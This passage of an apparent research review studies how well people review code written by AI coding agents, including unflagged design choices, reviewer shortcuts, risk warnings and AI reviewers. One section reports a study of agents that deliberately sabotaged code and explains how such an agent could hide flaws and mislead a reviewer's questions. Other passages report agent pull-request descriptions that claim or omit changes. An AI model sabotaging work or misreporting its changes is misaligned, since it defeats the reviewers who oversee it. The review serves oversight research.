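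The experiments may also have given participants few ways to review more carefully. The Microsoft engineers saw a description and a diff, but couldn't consult the wider codebase or question the author. Survey respondents say they run AI code, check the code around it and block it until someone resolves their doubts. An experiment with a single page of code would miss most of that. The Microsoft label also described an engineer who had used AI as a tool. That engineer could still answer for the code, whereas survey respondents worried about agent code that nobody owned.

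The second explanation probably accounts for much of the disagreement, because it fits both the reasons respondents gave and the lack of a label effect. If reviewers respond to visible faults, they have little reason to look harder at the judgment calls in a short, tidy change like the payment retry, even when they know an agent wrote it. Marking code as AI-written may therefore not make reviewers catch more mistakes.

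### What would settle it?

A better experiment would use whole pull requests, with their tests and the surrounding code, and plant mistakes in some of them. Each pull request would be attributed at random to a colleague or an agent, and reviewers could run the code and ask questions. The researchers would record how many of the planted mistakes each group found, how many false alarms it raised, how long its reviews took, and whether reviewers noticed the label. Rahman and colleagues also recommend measuring reviewers' confidence and their reliance on generated tests, and comparing a label alone with a package of evidence about the change.

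The participants should also answer the survey's questions a few weeks beforehand. If people who say they hold AI code to a higher standard do not examine it more closely, the survey answers reflect their intentions more than their behavior. If the agent label affects how people review whole pull requests but not isolated snippets, the earlier experiments were too narrow. If reviewers treat both labels alike but slow down when tests are weak or context is missing, they are responding to the pull request itself.

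Such an experiment would need about 390 reviewers for each label, each judging one faulty change, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the approval rate for faulty changes from 50% to 40%. That is about twice as many people as Singh and colleagues had in total, not counting anyone who reviews a correct change.

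## Do reviewers notice a judgment call that nobody flagged?

Reviewers probably don't often notice a judgment call that nobody flagged, but the evidence is indirect. No published experiment appears to have planted unflagged judgment calls in agents' pull requests and counted how many reviewers noticed them. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of philosophers' work on AI agents, lists the question of when developers stop noticing such decisions as open for research. Its examples are how long a new feature keeps users' data, whether it writes personal data to logs, and whether its screens work with a screen reader. An agent settles all of these when it adds a feature, and a developer may approve the pull request without anyone having deliberately chosen any of them.

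The closest study is *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), which tests whether the programming assistant Aporia helps developers discover and explain the design decisions in a task. Each participant does one open-ended task with Aporia and another with Claude Code. One task starts from a website where any logged-in user can see every paper and all its data, so solving it requires deciding who should see what. However, these participants direct the agent themselves, while a reviewer usually first sees the change when it is finished. The best evidence on reviewers comes from experiments on security flaws that were done before coding agents existed.

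### What a diff leaves out

One purpose of code review is to assess alternatives, according to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026). But a diff shows only the option the agent chose, so the reviewer of the payment retry has to think of the other one herself.

The agent's working log may contain more than its code changes. Fan (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, notes that these logs preserve intermediate decisions and failed attempts. Fan gave AI reviewers 339 implementations by coding agents, with and without the logs. Four ways of presenting or using the logs led the AI reviewers to find a larger share of the known review points, an increase of 4 to 7 percentage points. Human reviewers may gain less, because the logs can be long and include an alternative only if the agent considered one. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely signal uncertainty in everyday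 use.

### Four steps to an objection

To catch an unflagged judgment call, a reviewer has to read the passage, see that there was a choice, know what the team would want, and object. The chances in this table are invented, and each applies only to reviewers who completed the previous step.

| Step | In the payment example | Chance | Reviewers who get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the passage | Reads the last line of the retry | 0.8 | 80% |
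| See the choice | Notices that the first attempt sends a key and the retry doesn't | 0.4 | 32% |
| Know what the team would want | Knows how the payment service treats a missing key, and that the shop would rather lose a sale than charge twice | 0.6 | 19% |
| Object | Asks for a change before approving | 0.8 | 15% |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.154, so review catches about 15% of unflagged judgment calls, even though each step has at least a 40% chance of success. In the earlier example of an agent that guesses instead of asking, this catch rate means that a guess takes up an average of 3.4 hours, compared with a quarter of an hour for a question.

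The weakest step limits the catch rate most. If every reviewer read every line, the rate would rise only from 15% to 19%, but if twice as many readers noticed the choice, it would rise to 31%. Adding a second reviewer with the same chance of catching the choice would raise the rate to 28%, but only if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. Two colleagues who have never worked with the payment service will probably both miss the key.

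Reviewers don't always take these steps in order. A developer who once had to refund a hundred double charges will notice the missing key because she knows what it is for. A reviewer who sees the choice but doesn't know the right answer can ask "Should the retry reuse the key?" and let someone else answer. The steps still help identify where a review went wrong, because the remedy may be more time to read, better knowledge of the system or more willingness to object.

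### Can reviewers find a flaw they aren't looking for?

Two experiments led by Larissa Braz at the University of Zurich mainly concern the second step. In the first, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. Most participants worked in software, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The participants knew the study was about code review, but not that it was about security.

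Each participant's version contained one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by a failure to check input. Eighty people received code with an SQL injection vulnerability, a textbook flaw that lets an attacker enter database commands in an ordinary input field. The other 66 received code that accepted any whole number as an amount, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and those who had missed it could look again.

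| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it before the warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The SQL injection and the unchecked number were both visible in the code, and the same principle fixes both. The main difference is that developers have seen SQL injections before. The missing payment key is more like the unchecked number, because a function call with one fewer argument doesn't look like a textbook mistake.

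Careless reading probably doesn't explain the low detection rate. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and 56% of the reviewers who were given the unchecked number found it. Finding the bug didn't clearly predict whether someone found the vulnerability. The bug may have misled some reviewers, since eight of the explanations for missing the unchecked number said the reviewer had mistaken the bug for the vulnerability.

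The second experiment varied the instructions from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly. All participants were told to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group received no further instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general checklist of 22 items, and another received a checklist of seven items tailored to this change.

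| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Reviewers were much more likely to find the flaws when they were told to look for security problems. Many of those who missed the flaws without this instruction were therefore probably capable of finding them. The checklists had no clear additional effect. In the group without instructions, reviewers who missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. The only reviewer in that group who found it worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of logging.

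Some of the other explanations fit the later steps. Many reviewers didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and three said that finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility. One of them assumed that "some separate security assessment" would deal with it.

The group without instructions was small, so the true detection rate for the logged password could be as high as about 15%. The detection rates don't show whether the security instruction also led reviewers to object to sound code more often. The participants had never seen the program before, and colleagues who know a codebase may do better. On the other hand, security flaws are errors with names and known fixes, while a choice between a lost sale and a double charge has neither, and an instruction to look for security problems wouldn't necessarily make a reviewer think of it.

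### Choices that depend on code outside the diff

Some choices don't show up in the diff, so a reviewer can read every line and still miss them. When an agent writes a new function although the codebase already has one that does the same job, the diff shows only the new one. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests from one busy Python project. They used an AI model to score how closely each new function resembled each existing one, and kept the highest score for each pull request. These scores averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, where 1 is a perfect match. Agents seem to duplicate more, though a pull request that adds many functions has more chances to produce a high score.

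Huang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier over human comments from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful, less often angry or disgusted, and slightly sadder than comments on people's work. They conclude that reviewers overlook redundancy when code looks plausible.

This may be true, but the tone of a comment is poor evidence of what the reviewer noticed. A reviewer can calmly ask an agent to use the existing function, and she has less reason to get angry at a machine than at a colleague who should know better. In the count by Duma and colleagues, about a quarter of human comments on agent pull requests were commands to AI tools, which would probably sound neutral too. GitHub's review guide goes further than the paper and claims that reviewers "feel better about approving" agents' code, which the study didn't measure. Its advice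 to search the repository for an existing equivalent of every new helper function is still sensible, because reviewers can do that without suspecting a problem.

Omissions are harder to find this way, because there is no new function to search for. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code translate 12 features of a management system for shopping malls from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, into C#. The agent could read all the relevant old code and worked from a single prompt, with no human feedback. Alves, who maintains the system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old version. The agent preserved 70% of them overall, with 92% preserved in simple features and 47% in complex ones.

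In 94 of the 100 failures, the agent had left something out, and the other six were faulty implementations. The agent tended to keep rules that the old code stated as explicit checks and to lose those that were in a database filter, a configuration setting or the code behind a form. In one case, the old program emailed the people who had to approve a purchase and held the request until they acted. The new program saves the request without emailing them or waiting for their approval. In another case, the agent dropped a condition that kept invalid records out of a list of brands.

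Strictly speaking, these are errors rather than judgment calls, because the task was to reproduce the old behavior. But a reviewer who reads only the new code faces the same difficulty. The function that saves a purchase request looks complete, and she would have to know the old system to notice that the email is missing.

A list of rules makes the comparison much easier. A second engineer, who hadn't taken part in the migration, judged the 160 business rules separately and agreed with Alves on 149 (93%). Most disagreements were about rules that the agent had only partly carried over. For example, it had written a check for duplicate device numbers that no other part of the program used, and the second engineer still counted the rule as preserved. All of this comes from one system and one older model, and Alves both ran the migration and compiled the list.

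### Shortcuts reviewers take

Developers have developed ways to get through agents' code faster, and most of these make it easier to pass over a judgment call. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at a single large technology company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The researchers identified four shortcuts:

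- Treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
- Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- Skimming the output, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes for signs of trouble.
- Trusting the agent when the language, library or subject is unfamiliar.

A reviewer using any of these shortcuts would approve the payment retry. The code matches the plan, "wrap the payment call in a retry", whether or not it includes the key, and the tests pass either way. One participant checks the names and inputs of all functions before submitting code, but here the agent changed only the code inside one function. A reviewer who has never used the payment service can do little but trust the agent.

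The fourth shortcut shows why careful reading may not be enough. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and "they looked legit", but he was poorly placed to know what an experienced Go programmer would have done differently.

Other participants were stricter. One reads and approves every line of serious work because colleagues rely on him to know exactly how the code behaves. When an agent fixes one problem, it may also change unrelated code, so the reviewer has to reread everything after each round. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to this workload. The interviews can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through, and most of these developers gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to review. More mistakes probably get through on larger tasks, since Singh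 and colleagues found in their experiment that people accept wrong revisions more often when the code is complex.

### How much do passing tests leave open?

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how much of an agent's code the tests require. They took 7,660 successful solutions by 18 models, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python tasks, 11% of the blocks in an average solution were unneeded. Further checks showed that 89% of these unneeded blocks changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error.

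"Unneeded" can be a misleading word for such code. If the agent had included the key in the payment retry, this method would count the key as unneeded because no test fails without it, even though it prevents double charges. For a reviewer, the 11% is better understood as behavior that the tests don't check. It roughly indicates how often an agent could have chosen differently without making a test fail, although it misses choices inside blocks that are needed for some other reason.

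Developers' own solutions to the same tasks contained slightly more unneeded code, at 14%. On a set of longer tasks, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers. By a stricter measure, agents' solutions contained more unneeded code than developers' on SWE-bench Verified, so the study doesn't show that either group is better. The study shows that code can pass its tests and still contain unnoticed choices, whether an agent or a developer wrote it.

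The agents' own tests help least with this extra code. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the solutions, and the tests that agents had added caught 73% of the bugs in needed code but only 31% of those in unneeded code. When the researchers asked agents to look for unneeded code in their own changes, the agents found 36% of it, and about a third of the code they reported was needed.

People who know a project well do object to code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests. According to Goel and colleagues, about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. This is the most encouraging result for human review, and it suggests knowing the codebase matters a lot. But the maintainers knew they were judging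 changes for a study, and a count of their objections doesn't show what they missed.

### Accurate descriptions that omit the choice

A reviewer who can't read everything may rely on the pull request's description to decide where to look. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 agent pull requests and found a serious mismatch in 406 (1.7%). They also sorted by hand 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches. The most common problem, at 45%, was a description that claimed changes the code didn't contain. In 22%, the description left out significant changes, which is closer to an unflagged judgment call.

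Gong and colleagues scored each pull request on whether its description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. "Adds a retry for failed payment requests" would probably do well on all three, although it omits the key. The 1.7% therefore doesn't measure how often descriptions omit a choice.

Maintainers accepted 28% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, so it may not show that maintainers notice bad descriptions. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches, and maintainers accepted only 3% of those 234. Many of them may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and work-in-progress labels. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the paper's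 figures are about 62% for pull requests with serious mismatches and 82% for the others.

Cursor and Devin are more informative here because the most common error in their descriptions was leaving things out. The study found no clear difference in acceptance between these two agents' mismatched pull requests and their other ones, but with only 42 mismatches in total, it could easily have missed a difference. Still, there is no sign that maintainers reliably catch descriptions that say too little.

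### Why sabotage is a different problem

*Coding With "Enemy"*, a 2026 study of more than 100 developers working with AI agents that deliberately sabotaged the code, found that 94% of the developers did not detect the sabotage. This figure doesn't measure how often people miss an honest, unmentioned choice, because a sabotaging agent can pick a place where nobody is likely to look and mislead a reviewer who asks about the code. The agent in the payment example has no reason to do either. The missing key is in plain view, and a direct question about it would probably get a useful answer.

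In another respect, honest choices are harder to catch. Malicious code is wrong for any team, so a reviewer who understands it will object, but a reviewer who notices the missing key still has to work out whether this shop would want it. The remedies also differ, because asking an agent to list its choices may reveal some honest omissions, but an agent that is hiding something can leave it off the list.

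## Does pointing reviewers to a risk or a decision improve the review?

Reviewers find more flaws when they know what kind to look for, as the experiments with security instructions showed. A team might therefore warn reviewers that an agent's whole change is risky, or point them to one decision in it, such as the missing key in the payment retry. Risk warnings have made people review more actively and, in one small experiment, find more bugs. Researchers have barely tested whether naming a decision helps human reviewers. Both kinds of flag may also draw attention away from anything they don't mention.

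### An extra reviewer for Meta's riskiest changes

The largest test of a risk warning was a randomized trial at Meta. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*.

A language model reads each change and its title, summary and test plan, and estimates the probability that the change will cause an incident in production. If the estimate is in the top 5%, the review page shows a warning and highlights the suspicious lines. The system also adds a reviewer. Meta's recommendation software picks this person mainly for recent work on the same files and with the same author. The author can clear the warning by getting approval from this reviewer or another highly ranked one, or by adding a way to undo the change safely, such as a switch that turns the new code off. An author who tries to merge without either sees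 a dialog box, but can bypass it by giving a short reason.

The trial ran for five weeks and covered 15,794 high-risk changes. Meta randomly assigned 7,813 of them to this workflow and left the other 7,981 to its usual review.

| Measure | Difference under the new workflow |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes the author abandoned | +13.09% |
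| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% |
| Versions of the change | +4.89% |
| Rejections by reviewers | no clear difference |
| Time reviewers actively spent on the change | +0.97% |
| Time from publication to merge | +0.45% |

All of these differences are relative, and Paraspatki and colleagues don't report the actual shares. If 30% of high-risk changes ended below the threshold under the usual review, for example, a rise of 9.56% would bring that to about 33%, not almost 40%.

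The main outcome is also the model's score, not a count of defects or incidents. Authors had a reason to lower the score, because changes below the threshold didn't need the extra approval. Many probably did so by making the code safer, but the model also reads the summary and test plan, so rewording those might lower the score without changing the code. The rise in abandoned changes is ambiguous too, since authors may have dropped bad changes or good ones. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not translate into fewer incidents.

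Adding a reviewer increased active review time by less than 1%, so many of the added reviewers may have contributed little. Engineers had complained that the software often picked people who didn't know the relevant code, so Meta built a new recommender that gives more weight to recent, substantial work with the author and the files. Meta tested it for two weeks on 5,372 changes in the top 2.5%. Both groups got the warning and an extra reviewer, and differed only in how that reviewer was chosen. With the new recommender, active review time rose by 10.79% and the recommended reviewers made 9.94% more comments, but the share of changes that ended below the threshold didn't clearly change. Either the extra review time uncovered few additional problems, or the score doesn't reflect the problems that were found.

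The main trial tested the warning, the additional reviewer and the dialog box together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the effect. It also didn't separate agents' changes from people's.

### Showing reviewers the history of the code

In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues did count bugs. They built Gherald, a tool that shows reviewers separate risk scores for a change's author, files and methods (named blocks of code within a file). The change author's risk score is 1 minus the average of three values between 0 and 1, for experience with the project, recent activity and familiarity with the files. An author with values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 has a risk score of 0.9. Files and methods score higher if bugs have made up a large share of their recent history. Gherald doesn't show which line is suspicious or what might be wrong.

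Each of the 48 participants ranked three small Java changes by risk and then reviewed them for bugs. Two of the three contained known bugs, but the researchers didn't tell participants how many to expect.

| | With Gherald | Without Gherald |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 22 |
| Found at least one known bug | 13 (50%) | 5 (23%) |
| Average share of known bugs found | 30% | 12% |
| Average agreement with the correct risk ranking (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.53 |

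The share of participants who found a bug differed by 27 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 26 points, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing. Yu and colleagues had calculated that they needed 106 participants, but 90 finished, and they excluded 42 of those for reasons such as skipped tasks, superficial reviews and implausible completion times. They also counted only known bugs, so the study has no false-alarm rate. Participants with Gherald may have found more bugs partly because they objected to more code.

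A score like this needs some adjustment for agents. If an agent works through a developer's account, the score uses her record, so the change looks as safe as if she had written it herself. The history of the files is more useful than the record of the account. If earlier changes to the shop's payment code had led to refunds, knowing that would help a reviewer of the retry.

Before building Gherald, Yu and colleagues tried JITLine, an existing model that predicts which changes contain bugs, on two open-source projects. Only 49% of the changes it flagged in the first project and 30% in the second were faulty. It flagged 17% of all the faulty changes in the first project and 12% in the second, so a team that relaxed its reviews of unflagged changes would review more than 80% of the faulty changes less carefully.

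### Does an existing comment narrow attention?

In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli tested whether flagging one problem makes reviewers overlook others. They had 85 developers review code, some with an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug in view. When the comment described a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, participants who saw it were more likely to find another bug of that type and no less likely to find bugs of other types.

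This is encouraging for flags on unusual decisions. A comment on the missing payment key might prompt a reviewer to check whether the refund code has the same problem. But a list headed "Decisions for your review" looks complete, so it might suggest that the rest of the code is fine, which a single comment from a colleague doesn't.

### What can an agent's log tell a reviewer?

The log of an agent's work is an obvious source for such a list. *Information Needs in Code Review* compares what reviewers need to know with what a log records. It starts from seven needs that an earlier study found in 900 review discussions, and adds four that matter more when an agent writes the code. These are some of them:

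| What the reviewer needs to know | What the log may contain |
|---|---|
| Would another solution be better? | Edits the agent tried and reversed |
| Why does the code look like this? | The reasoning the agent gave before each edit |
| How does it fit the surrounding code? | Files the agent read, and search results it never opened |
| Was the change needed? | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit |
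| Did anyone test it properly? | Checks after the last edit, who wrote them, and whether the agent altered them |
| What else could it affect? | Whether the agent looked for other code that uses the part it changed |
| Which agent, model and prompt produced it? | All three |
| Who has the expertise to judge it? | Nothing |

From the log, a reviewer can fully answer only the question about the agent, model and prompt. Most of the other entries are clues that the reviewer still has to interpret. In the payment example, the log might show that the agent never opened the payment service's documentation. That would give the reviewer a reason to check how the service handles a second request, though it wouldn't reveal the missing key. The log doesn't show which colleague knows the service well.

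*Information Needs in Code Review* proposes a short summary for each pull request, produced mostly by fixed rules. Every item would cite the step in the log it came from. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation, not as an observed fact, and would distinguish the project's tests from scripts the agent wrote to check itself. It is not yet known whether the summaries help reviewers. A planned experiment would compare reviewers who see the diff alone, the raw log or the summary, mainly by how often they approve incorrect changes.

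### When more evidence makes reviewers reject everything

Experiments on AI reviewers show how such a summary could go wrong. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues gave six AI models the results of 154 coding tasks done by GPT-5.4. Hidden tests had shown that 101 of the results were faulty, mostly because the agent had left something out. In one task, the agent had to make a database query reject any value other than true or false. It added a check that looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 still gets through.

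Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, accepted all nine incomplete changes in an initial set when it saw only the diff. Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers an evidence packet with the changed code, the requirements and an unchecked list of possible problems. For the query, the packet included the right hint, that comparing values this way can give surprising results for 0 and 1. But it also included warnings that would appear on many correct changes, such as a note that the agent had edited a test file. With these packets, Llama-3.1-8B caught most of the faulty changes but also rejected 75.5% of the correct ones.

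The table covers the 122 changes outside the initial set (90 faulty and 32 correct). For the last two columns, the reviewers also saw the hidden test results.

| AI reviewer | Faulty changes rejected, unchecked packet | Correct changes rejected, unchecked packet | Faulty changes rejected, with test results | Correct changes rejected, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
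| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the unchecked packets, most reviewers rejected faulty and correct changes at similar rates, so their verdicts did little to distinguish the two. Nearly all of them did well once they saw reliable test results. In practice, teams don't have those results, since they would then already know whether the change was correct.

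Guo and colleagues therefore tried tests that another AI model generated for each change, and kept only those that failed on the old code. Rejecting the agent's new code when it also failed the test was right 82% of the time, but accepting the code when it passed was right only 30% of the time. That is barely better than accepting changes at random, which would have been right about 26% of the time. Passing the test that came with the payment retry is likewise weak evidence that the change is correct.

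Precise flags worked much better than general warnings. In 15 cases, the researchers had deleted one piece of logic from a correct solution. Naming the missing piece in the packet raised Llama-3.1-8B's detection rate from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. The researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it, so this result shows that correct flags help, but not how to produce them.

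People may respond differently from these models and would probably recognize a note about an edited test file as routine. But studies of flags shown to human reviewers should count false alarms too.

### Organizing a review around commitments

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried a more precise kind of flag on people. Their tool, Consensus Control, organizes a review around the project's commitments and links each one to the relevant code and evidence. One commitment for a question game was that every question has exactly three hints. The tool showed that the code adds hints if there are too few but doesn't remove extra ones, so the reviewer can ask specifically where the code enforces the upper limit. The tool disabled approval in this case because nobody had run the required checks.

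Ten experienced users of coding agents tried the tool on their own projects for three days and reported understanding the agents' changes more clearly and quickly. They then reviewed two cases in each of three text formats, giving 20 answers per format. The first format presented excerpts from the sources, the second organized the same facts in a linked list, and the third also showed how the facts depend on each other. Participants scored 18 out of 20 with the excerpts and 20 out of 20 with each of the other formats. Both lost points came from one person who interpreted a label differently but still made the right decision.

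The tool produced no measurable gain, but the test left almost no room for one. The plain excerpts already contained the relevant facts, so participants didn't have to find the problem in a codebase. Every case also required an objection, so a participant who objected to everything would have been right every time. Ratings of mental demand were nearly the same for all three formats, at 47 to 48 out of 100. Wang and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and call for harder cases.

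### Do better descriptions help?

A sentence in the pull request description can flag a risk or a decision without any new tool. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) measured features such as headings, lists, code blocks and polite phrases in the descriptions of 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev. They found that pull requests with more structured descriptions got faster responses and decisions.

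This doesn't show that structure improves review. The study compared five agents, and Codex, the only one that often used headings and lists, also made smaller changes. The median time to a decision was 0.02 hours, just over a minute, for Codex's pull requests and 13 hours for Copilot's. Hardly anyone can review a change carefully in a minute, and most Codex pull requests in this dataset never entered review. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the association. They didn't measure how many defects reviewers caught.

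The description's content is more likely to matter than its appearance. For the payment retry, one plain sentence would direct the reviewer to the decision: "The second attempt does not reuse the payment key."

### Proposals for standard packs

Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, propose two standard documents that would make agents state such things. An agent would submit a Consultation Request Pack when it needs a person's judgment during the work, and a Merge-Readiness Pack with evidence for the finished change. People would answer each pack with a written resolution that the team stores alongside the code.

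*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a more specific form of the consultation request. The agent stops and states its question, the options it considered, the part of the specification that leaves the question open, and the consequences of each option. The team adds the answer to the specification so that no agent has to ask again. For the payment retry, a request might look like this:

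| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the second attempt carry the same key as the first? |
| Instruction that leaves it open | "Retry failed payment requests" |
| Option 1 | Reuse the key. No customer pays twice, but the service may return the stored failure and the shop loses the sale. |
| Option 2 | Leave out the key. The shop saves the sale, but a customer may pay twice. |

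Someone who knows the business could answer this in a minute without reading any code. This format comes closest of any in this section to turning an unflagged judgment call into a deliberate decision. But both packs are only proposals, and neither paper tests whether people who receive them make better decisions.

### What happens to the unflagged parts?

When an agent writes its own flags, it decides where the reviewer looks. Even an honest agent will leave out choices it didn't notice. When Guo and colleagues planted 24 omissions in agents' work, the agents' own reports revealed 19. That rate would be useful if it held in ordinary work, but a reviewer who assumed the reports were complete would miss the other five.

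Whether flags help overall depends on how many judgment calls they cover and how much attention reviewers have left for the rest. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that reviewers catch 15% of judgment calls without flags, and that a flag raises this to 60%. If flags cover half of the calls, reviewers catch 30% overall even if they ignore everything else. If flags cover only a tenth, the flagged calls contribute 6 percentage points, and reviewers have to catch at least 10% of the unflagged calls to do as well as before. If they catch fewer than that, the flags are harmful, but a team would have trouble noticing because reviewers would be catching most of the flagged calls.

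Spadini and colleagues found no such loss of attention, but they tested a single comment on a short piece of code. The Meta trial followed only changes in the top 5%, so it doesn't show whether the additional reviewers spent less time on the other 95%.

### Checking a sample of what nobody flagged

A team can find out what its agents fail to flag by closely reviewing a random sample of unflagged changes. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes in a quarter and flag a decision in 100 of them. The team randomly picks 50 of the other 900 and gives each to someone who knows that part of the system and has time to read it properly. In two of the 50, the reviewer finds a judgment call that the agent should have flagged.

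Two of the 50 sampled changes (4%) contained such a call, so the best estimate is 36 of the 900 unflagged changes. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, and its 95% range is roughly 4 to 123 changes. If the true share were 13.7%, or 123 changes, a sample of 50 would contain two or fewer of them only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.49%, or about 4 changes, the sample would contain two or more only 2.5% of the time.

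The team can use this to estimate how much its flags cover. If 40 of the 100 flagged changes contained a decision that needed a person, the flags caught 40 of an estimated 76 such changes, or 53%. Because the number of misses is uncertain, coverage could be from about 25% to 91%.

A larger sample narrows the range. Eight misses in a sample of 200 would give the same estimate of 36, with a range of about 16 to 70. At half an hour per change, checking 200 changes takes 100 hours, compared with 25 hours for 50. A sample of 50 with no misses is still compatible with as many as 64 misses among the 900.

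These calculations assume that the person checking the sample finds every unflagged decision. If she finds only half, the best estimate doubles to 72. She should therefore read the code before the agent's description, so that the description doesn't steer her attention as it steered the first reviewer's.

Small random samples are especially unreliable for measuring rare problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so overlooking one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A team can get more information from the same effort by sampling risky code more heavily, as long as it weights the results afterwards.

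For example, suppose that 100 of the 900 unflagged changes affect payments, and the team checks 25 of those and 25 of the other 800. If it finds two misses among the payment changes and none elsewhere, it should estimate 8 misses in the payment code (2 ÷ 25 × 100) and none in the rest. Treating the 50 as one random sample would give an estimate of 36. The other 800 could still contain as many as 110 misses, because the team checked only 25 of them. But the team now has evidence that its agents leave out decisions about payments, and it can require someone who knows the payment service to review those changes whether or not the agent flags anything.

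## What changes when an AI reviewer reads the code first?

Many teams now have an AI reviewer read each pull request before a person does. Its comments can flag a judgment call that the coding agent left out of the pull request description. In recent tests, the best AI reviewers found most known bugs in public code. They did worse when code was wrong only because it broke a rule that wasn't written in the code, and many judgment calls depend on such rules.

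### How an AI reviewer works

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes one such tool, Code Review. When someone opens a pull request, the tool starts several AI agents that search the change for bugs in parallel. Agents then check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The tool posts one summary comment on the pull request, plus comments on the lines with bugs. Large or complex changes get more agents. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15–25. A person still has to approve the pull request, because Code Review doesn't.

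GitHub's reviewer, Copilot code review, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In March 2026, GitHub announced that it now works as an agent that looks up other parts of the repository (*Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture*). This could help with the payment retry, because a reviewer that opens the function behind `send_payment` can see what happens to a request without a key.

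### What Anthropic's figures leave out

Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it did so to 54% by March 2026. The tool probably wrote most of the additional comments, so the increase doesn't show that people review more. Code Review found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

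In one case, the AI reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said they would not have caught it alone.

None of these figures is a detection rate, because they don't show how many bugs the tool missed. The 1% is also a weak measure of false alarms, because an engineer can ignore a finding without marking it as incorrect. Anthropic doesn't report how many findings led to a fix.

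### Do projects review better once AI joins in?

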